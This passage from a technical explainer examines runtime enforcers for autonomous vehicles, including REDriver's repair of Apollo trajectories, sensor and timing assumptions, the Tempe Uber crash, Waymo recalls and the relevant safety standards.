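The change does not yet make the plan lawful, because the waypoint at 8 seconds is still 0.75 metres past the stop line. To reach it, the car would have to average 8.3 m/s over the last two seconds, faster than any speed in the original plan. REDriver ignores how changing one waypoint affects the others, since accounting for this would mean rebuilding the planner. Apollo keeps producing new trajectories, so REDriver has more chances to correct the plan before the car reaches the line. Real trajectories also have hundreds of waypoints, which makes each change less abrupt.

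If a change lowers the smoothed robustness, REDriver halves the change until the robustness rises. Sun and colleagues prove that repeated halving always eventually raises the robustness. The higher value can still be negative, so the proof establishes an improvement but not soundness.

Some rules concern commands that the trajectory does not contain, such as switching on the fog lights in fog. A second module checks these commands after the control module has run. Most of them are on-or-off values, so the second module can simply try the alternatives.

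### REDriver's results in Apollo

Sun and colleagues tested REDriver with Apollo 6.0 and 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator. They used rules from Chinese traffic law and scenarios in which Apollo was known to break them. Of the 14 rules and sub-rules they list, REDriver enforced seven, which cover traffic lights, lane changes and a speed limit. The other seven needed functions the simulator lacked, such as fog lights. They counted a rule as enforced if the car complied in more than half of the runs, which is a lenient standard for a traffic law. With the best threshold for each rule, the average compliance rate rose by 30 to 56 percentage points.

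For the traffic-light rules, they ran three scenarios 100 times with each threshold. The table gives the number of runs in which Apollo 7.0 complied.

| Scenario | Apollo alone | REDriver, $\theta=0$ | REDriver, $\theta=0.6$ | REDriver, $\theta=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction | 40 | 73 | 98 | 81 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 | 26 | 91 | 24 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 39 |

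At the first two junctions, Apollo was too cautious and hesitated at green lights when it had room to pass. REDriver made it drive on, and the average journey at the double-lined junction fell from 71 to 45 seconds at $\theta=0.6$. These results measure compliance with the law, and some interventions made the car less cautious. Such interventions are safe only if the sensors have not missed anything, and Sun and colleagues assume accurate sensor data. At the T-junction, heavy traffic led Apollo to issue stop commands, which override the planned trajectory, so some of REDriver's changes had no effect.

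The threshold has to leave enough time to react without triggering needless changes. Up to $\theta=0.9$, REDriver changed between 2.5% and 9% of planned trajectories. At $\theta=1$ and above, it changed between 17% and 52%, because many valid trajectories have a robustness of exactly 1. The average change stayed below 1 metre at every threshold.

Checking and repairing a plan took less than 2.5 ms on average and never more than 12 ms. Sun and colleagues report that this is no more than 6% of the time Apollo needs to produce a trajectory, though their table includes a value of 6.35%.

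*FixDrive* (2025), a later system in the same line of work, changes how the planner behaves instead of editing each trajectory. It generates short scripts in a language called µDrive, such as one that adjusts the following, yielding, overtaking and stopping distances whenever another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. FixDrive then replays the scenario in simulation and counts a repair as successful only if the car commits no violation. Before the repair, Apollo complied in fewer than half of the runs in the test scenarios, and often in none. The paper's title puts the cost of a repair at $0.08 per violation. The replay shows that a script fixes the simulated case, while an enforcer can also respond to situations that nobody has simulated.

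### Comparing the systems

| System | Policy language | Intervention | Test setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime interchange, Pearce and colleagues | VDTA | selects a group of controllers | F1/10 car, up to 3 cars and 2 pedestrians | crash rate of up to 85.5% reduced to at most 0.6% |
| Dependability cage, Aniculaesei and colleagues | state machine with LiDAR and camera checks | emergency stop, then a human decision | model car and full-size vehicle at up to about 20 km/h | stopped at least 1 m before the obstacle after tuning |
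| Simplex-Drive, Chen and colleagues | conditions for switching | hands control to a safe controller | simulated lane changes in dense traffic | always safe, as reported |
| Mission-level assurance, Tsai and Hariri | sets of admissible vehicle and mission states | rejects a command and activates a fallback | highway-env with injected faults | mission success raised from 44% to 73% |
| Asmeta enforcer, Bombarda and colleagues | abstract state machine with RSS | replaces a manoeuvre | highway-env, ordinary and hostile agents | 210 crashes in 400 runs without it, 1 in 800 with it |
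| REDriver, Sun and colleagues | STL | changes the planned trajectory | Apollo in LGSVL | 7 of 14 traffic rules enforced |

Ranking the three approaches by these results would be meaningless, partly because the results measure different things. A car that never crashes may still break traffic laws or abandon its mission. The size of each improvement also depends on how badly the unprotected car drove, since a competent driving system would have left fewer failures to prevent. Pearce and colleagues started with a car that could not slow down, Bombarda and colleagues included agents trained to crash, and Sun and colleagues chose scenarios in which Apollo was known to fail.

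Even the two systems tested in highway-env faced different tasks, since one had to complete missions despite a faulty planner and the other had to avoid collisions for 100 seconds. The overheads are not comparable either, because the 2.2% for runtime interchange is relative to a few small controllers, while the 6% for REDriver is relative to Apollo's entire trajectory planning. A fair comparison would run all the systems on the same driving software, in the same scenarios and with the same faults, and count needless interventions as well as prevented violations.

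## What the guarantee assumes about sensors, rules and hardware

An enforcer's proof is about a trace, and the trace consists of signals inside the car. In the braking policy, let $\hat O_t$ be the obstacle report at tick $t$, $B_t$ the controller's brake command and $B'_t$ the command that the enforcer releases. This policy never causes an input edit, so the guarantee is

$$\text{for all } \hat O_1,\dots,\hat O_n \text{ and } B_1,\dots,B_n:\quad (\hat O_1,B'_1)\cdots(\hat O_n,B'_n)\ \text{does not lead to Violated.}$$

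The guarantee holds for any controller and any sequence of sensor reports, even if the controller is hostile or the reports are false. It does not refer to the real obstacle or the car's real deceleration. To conclude that the car will not hit anything, an engineer must also assume that the reports describe the road accurately, that the policy specifies the right behaviour, and that the hardware carries out each command on time.

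### Obstacles that the sensors miss or report late

Suppose a lorry blocks the lane and the perception software never reports it. Every event is then $(0,0)$, the automaton stays in Clear, and the car hits the lorry at 20 m/s. The trace satisfies the policy, so the enforcer changes no commands and the log records no violation.

A late report can have a similar result. The 41.3 m threshold assumes that the first report comes while the car is at least 39.3 m from the obstacle. If it comes at 30 m and the controller uses all three permitted ticks, the car starts braking at 24 m and hits the obstacle at about 10.6 m/s, again without violating the policy.

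The assumption is easier to test if engineers state it as a requirement on perception, for example that the software must report every obstacle at most $n$ ticks after it crosses the threshold. They can then add $nTv$ to the threshold, where $T$ is the length of a tick and $v$ is the speed. The proof still depends on perception meeting this requirement, but testers can measure how often it does.

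### A monitor that has to find its own traffic light

*Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) reports such measurements for a monitor in the AirSim simulator. A neural network finds traffic lights in the camera image, and LiDAR measures their distance. The researchers placed the car at 27 distances between 1 and 85 m from its light, with other lights nearby, and ran each case once.

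The monitor found the relevant light in every case up to 76 m and in none beyond that. For a red light, a stopping rule with the same timing as the braking policy needs $v^2/2a+4Tv$ metres. A range of 76 m is therefore enough for speeds up to about 28 m/s if the car can brake at 6 m/s², but only up to about 20 m/s if it can brake at 3 m/s².

Close to the junction, the monitor classified some irrelevant traffic lights as applying to the car. It misclassified one or two lights at 20 to 25 m, two or three at 10 to 20 m, and three or four below 10 m. A red light for another lane could make the car brake needlessly, and a green one could cause the monitor to miss the car's own red light. Since the errors occurred only below 25 m, one remedy might be to identify the relevant light from further away and keep tracking it.

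In a separate experiment, the car approached a red light at 30, 50 or 70 km/h and committed no violations in 100 runs. The roads were straight, and the simulator could not provide the rain and fog that the researchers had planned to test.

The monitor also assumes that it reliably detects the change from green to amber, and its formal rules depend heavily on this. Let $d$ be the distance to the stop line, $X_C$ the minimum stopping distance, and $X_0$ the greatest distance from which the car can still cross before the amber phase ends. The rules are:

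- If the light is red or amber and $d=X_C$, the car brakes gently.
- If the light changes from green to amber and $X_0<d<X_C$, the car makes an emergency stop.
- If the light changes from green to amber and $d\leq X_0$, the car drives on.

If the camera misses the change and first reports amber one tick later, when the car is already closer than $X_C$, none of the rules applies, so an enforcer built from them would allow any command. The same happens if the camera first detects a red light at 20 m and $X_C$ is 30 m. The first rule also requires the distance to equal $X_C$ exactly, but a car at 13 m/s moves 1.3 m in a 100 ms tick and will usually skip that value. The researchers' code avoids this problem by using an inequality with a tolerance, so it implements a different rule from the one in the formula.

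### False alarms and repeated readings

Perception software can also report obstacles that do not exist, and each false report may cause needless braking. A common remedy is to require several readings before $O$ becomes 1, but this delays the response to real obstacles.

The table shows the trade-off for a hypothetical detector that takes ten readings per second. It reports a false obstacle in one of 1,000 readings of an empty road and detects a real obstacle in nine of ten readings. Errors in different readings are independent.

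| Readings required | Average time between false alarms | Average readings until a real obstacle counts | Real obstacles still unconfirmed after 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 1.1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2 in a row | 28 hours | 2.3 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 2 of the last 3 | 14 hours | 2.2 | 1 in 430,000 |
| 3 in a row | 3.2 years | 3.7 | 1 in 190 |

Requiring three readings in a row almost eliminates false alarms, but a single missed reading restarts the count. Accepting two of the last three tolerates one miss but gives twice as many false alarms as requiring two in a row. An automaton can express any of these rules by storing the last two readings. At 20 m/s, each additional reading adds at least 2 m to the threshold distance.

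Real errors are rarely independent. A reflection that resembles an obstacle may persist for many ticks, and a pedestrian in dark clothing may be hard to detect at every tick. Repeated readings from the same sensor then help much less than the table suggests. A second sensor of a different type may help more.

### One second without braking in Tempe

Concern about false alarms contributed to a rule that delayed braking before a fatal crash. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data.

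| Time before impact | Speed | What the driving system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s to 2.7 s | about 20 m/s | switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | 19.9 m/s | classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | predicted a collision and began a one-second suppression of braking |
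| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |

The system tracked the pedestrian for all 5.6 seconds, but it discarded her previous positions whenever it changed her classification. It therefore repeatedly predicted that she would stand still or move along the neighbouring lane. An automaton that resets its clock at every change of class would have the same weakness. Before the final 1.2 seconds, no classification lasted longer than 1.1 seconds.

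The suppression was a timed rule that made the system wait one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down until about one second before the crash. After the delay, the system would brake to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it slowed gradually.

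The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the point of impact when the suppression began. The Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². Braking this hard then would have stopped it in just under 21 m, although a brake delay of a tenth of a second would have used up that margin. At 7 m/s², the car would still have hit the pedestrian, at about 8 m/s instead of 17. If the deceleration had also built up at no more than 5 m/s³, the impact speed would have been about 15.5 m/s. The system's braking limits therefore mattered as well as the delay from the suppression.

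The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. An enforcer that applied the system's emergency rule exactly would have allowed the same commands. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake to its limit even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The NTSB also criticised the company's oversight and safety culture, so the timed rule was only one of several factors.

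Whether the braking policy would have done better depends on the definition of $O$. If $O$ covers only objects in the car's predicted path, it becomes 1 no earlier than 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car is about 28 m away, which is too late for a full stop at 6 m/s². If $O$ covers every object within 41.3 m, it becomes 1 about 2.2 seconds before impact, which is early enough, but the car would then also brake for cyclists riding safely in the next lane.

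### Cars that stopped and then drove on

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis because some had stopped or slowed for a school bus but moved on before its signals ended. US drivers must generally remain stopped while the bus's red lights flash and its stop arm is out. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the software had calculated that the cars might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature that did this already existed, but the fault appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

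An enforcer could prevent this kind of error. A suitable automaton enters a location called Held when the car stops for a bus with active signals. Until the bus has switched off its lights and retracted its arm, any command to move leads to the trap location. The rule uses no predictions, so a new prediction method could not change it. Conflicting policies need an order of priority, so the engineer would still have to rank this rule above the one about impeding other vehicles.

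The enforcer would also need the correct status of the bus. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. An enforcer that accepted this answer would have let the car leave Held. A safer design would let a human add a reason to stop, but not cancel one that the car's sensors still report.

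Waymo finished updating the recalled software in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had occurred after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

A stop rule can also be too weak because it does not specify how much the car must slow down. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 Waymo vehicles that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. In the incident that led to the recall, a car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The braking policy has a similar weakness. $B=1$ only means that the controller commands the brake, so even light braking satisfies the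 policy. A rule for flooded roads should require the car to reach zero speed before the water. When Waymo filed the recall in May 2026, it was still developing a final remedy and had restricted where and when the cars could drive, which is a sensible response when no reliable rule is available yet.

Another recall followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer directing traffic before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* does not explain the software fault. For a timed rule, the question is how long an instruction remains valid when the person who gave it is out of sight. The braking policy's Pending location handles a similar problem by ignoring a missing obstacle report.

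Fallback actions depend on assumptions too. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise attributed the manoeuvre to software that mistook the impact for a side collision. Pulling over is often better than blocking a lane, but it is unsafe if somebody may be under the car. A rule for the period after a collision could require the car to remain stationary until a person has checked its surroundings, although it might then block traffic.

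### Late ticks and faults in the enforcer

The braking policy allows three ticks, which take 0.3 seconds only if no tick lasts longer than 100 ms. If heavy computation stretches each tick to 250 ms, the same three ticks take 0.75 seconds, and a car at 20 m/s travels 15 m instead of 6 m. The automaton counts ticks, so it does not detect the delay. The WCRT-based bound on clock error also fails, since it requires the WCRT to be a true maximum.

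As with the pacemaker, response times measured in tests do not establish such a maximum. Aniculaesei and Elhajji's monitor typically reacted in 40 to 65 ms, below the 100 ms limit they adopted. But they ran it in Python inside a Linux virtual machine on a Windows desktop, a setup that does not guarantee a maximum response time.

An independent hardware timer can reduce this problem. At the start of each tick, the enforcer reads from the timer how long ago the previous tick started and increases $x$ by the number of tick lengths that have passed, rounded up. If a tick takes 250 ms, $x$ increases by 3 instead of 1. If the deadline arrives before the next tick starts, the timer has to issue the brake command itself, as it does when the controller hangs.

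Faults can also affect the enforcer's own memory. The braking policy has six situations, which can be encoded in three bits. Suppose Clear has the code 000 and Braking the code 100. If radiation or a hardware defect flips the first bit while the car is braking for an obstacle, the enforcer continues from Clear and lets the controller release the brake for three ticks. Adding a parity bit makes the number of ones in every valid code even, so any single flip produces an invalid code. The enforcer can then detect the fault and start a default manoeuvre. A parity bit does not detect two simultaneous flips or an error in the transition table.

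Running the enforcer on a separate processor protects it when the driving software crashes or overloads its computer. Two processors running the enforcer can compare their results, and with three, two can outvote one that fails. However, every copy has the same policy mistakes, and if all the copies receive $O$ from one perception program, they all miss any obstacle that program misses. A separate distance sensor would make the check less dependent on that program.

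The car in Tempe had a second safety system, installed by Volvo, with functions for avoiding or mitigating pedestrian collisions. It was inactive at the time of the crash because it was designed to switch off during tests of Uber's system. A backup can prevent a crash only if it stays on and can apply the brakes while the main system is running.

### From the brake command to the brakes

The enforcer's output is an electrical signal, and the car slows down only after the brakes respond. If they take 0.2 seconds to start working, a car at 20 m/s travels another 4 m. The braking force then takes time to build up. If deceleration rises at a constant rate $j$ until it reaches $a$, the stopping distance increases by

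$$\frac{va}{2j}-\frac{a^3}{24j^2}.$$

With $v=20$ m/s, $a=6$ m/s² and Uber's limit of $j=5$ m/s³, this adds 11.6 m. The threshold distance in the braking policy rises from 41.3 m to about 53 m, or to 57 m with the initial 0.2-second delay. An emergency system should therefore have a much higher limit on $j$ than one designed for comfort.

Worn brakes or a wet road can make the car stop more slowly. A monitor can detect this by comparing commands with measured deceleration, for example by requiring at least 3 m/s² within five ticks of a full brake command. If the car does not reach this value, the monitor can activate a second braking system or warn a human operator. An enforcer that may edit inputs should not apply this rule, because it could satisfy the rule by altering the measured deceleration.

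Aniculaesei and Elhajji assume that the sensors, actuators and communication links work normally. They propose testing their monitor with deliberate faults and adjusting its rules when a component deteriorates. If the brakes lose power, for example, they could raise the braking policy's threshold distance or lower the car's maximum speed.

### What the standards require

Two international standards divide these problems by their cause. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as memory errors, missed ticks and failed processors. It assigns each safety requirement an integrity level according to the risk. ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a preliminary edition in 2019, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction because the intended function is inadequate, such as when a camera cannot identify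 the relevant traffic light or a rule delays braking for too long.

Aniculaesei and Elhajji interpret ISO 21448 as requiring systems at higher levels of automation to monitor themselves and their surroundings, and to start a fallback when conditions leave the permitted range. They cite ISO 26262 to support fallbacks such as driving slowly to the roadside after a fault. Neither standard provides an automaton for these tasks.

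In *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation*, Awaad, Elged and colleagues had to write their own rules when they used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to test Baidu Apollo in the CARLA simulator. They linked a safe-distance rule to ISO 26262, a collision-rate rule to ISO 21448 and a speed-limit rule to both. Their monitor found no violations in a normal run of 135 seconds. After they changed Apollo's code to double the speed limit, it reported 227 violations in 120 seconds. The counts depend on how long violations last as well as how often they occur, because the monitor checks each event separately. For example, one collision produced many violations of the collision-rate rule.

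The safe-distance rule depends on numbers that Awaad and colleagues chose for the simulation. Their response time of 0.01 seconds gives a safe distance of about 49 m when both cars drive at 20 m/s. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and the same acceleration and braking limits, the distance is 79 m. A rule derived from a standard can also contain mistakes. Their printed program adds the maximum braking rate in one place where the RSS formula uses the maximum acceleration, which makes the rule stricter by 0.3 m at 0.01 seconds and by 18 m at 0.5 seconds.

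UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the system to carry out an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent, braking up to the vehicle's full performance if necessary. The regulation treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as such a manoeuvre. A design like Uber's, which deliberately withheld hard braking when braking could no longer prevent a collision, would be hard to reconcile with the emergency manoeuvre requirement.

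None of these documents requires a manufacturer to use a formally derived enforcer. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification for software at its higher integrity levels, but manufacturers can choose other methods. A manufacturer that builds an enforcer from a timed automaton can include a correctness proof in the safety case, but still needs separate evidence for the sensors, the choice of rules, the timing and the brakes.
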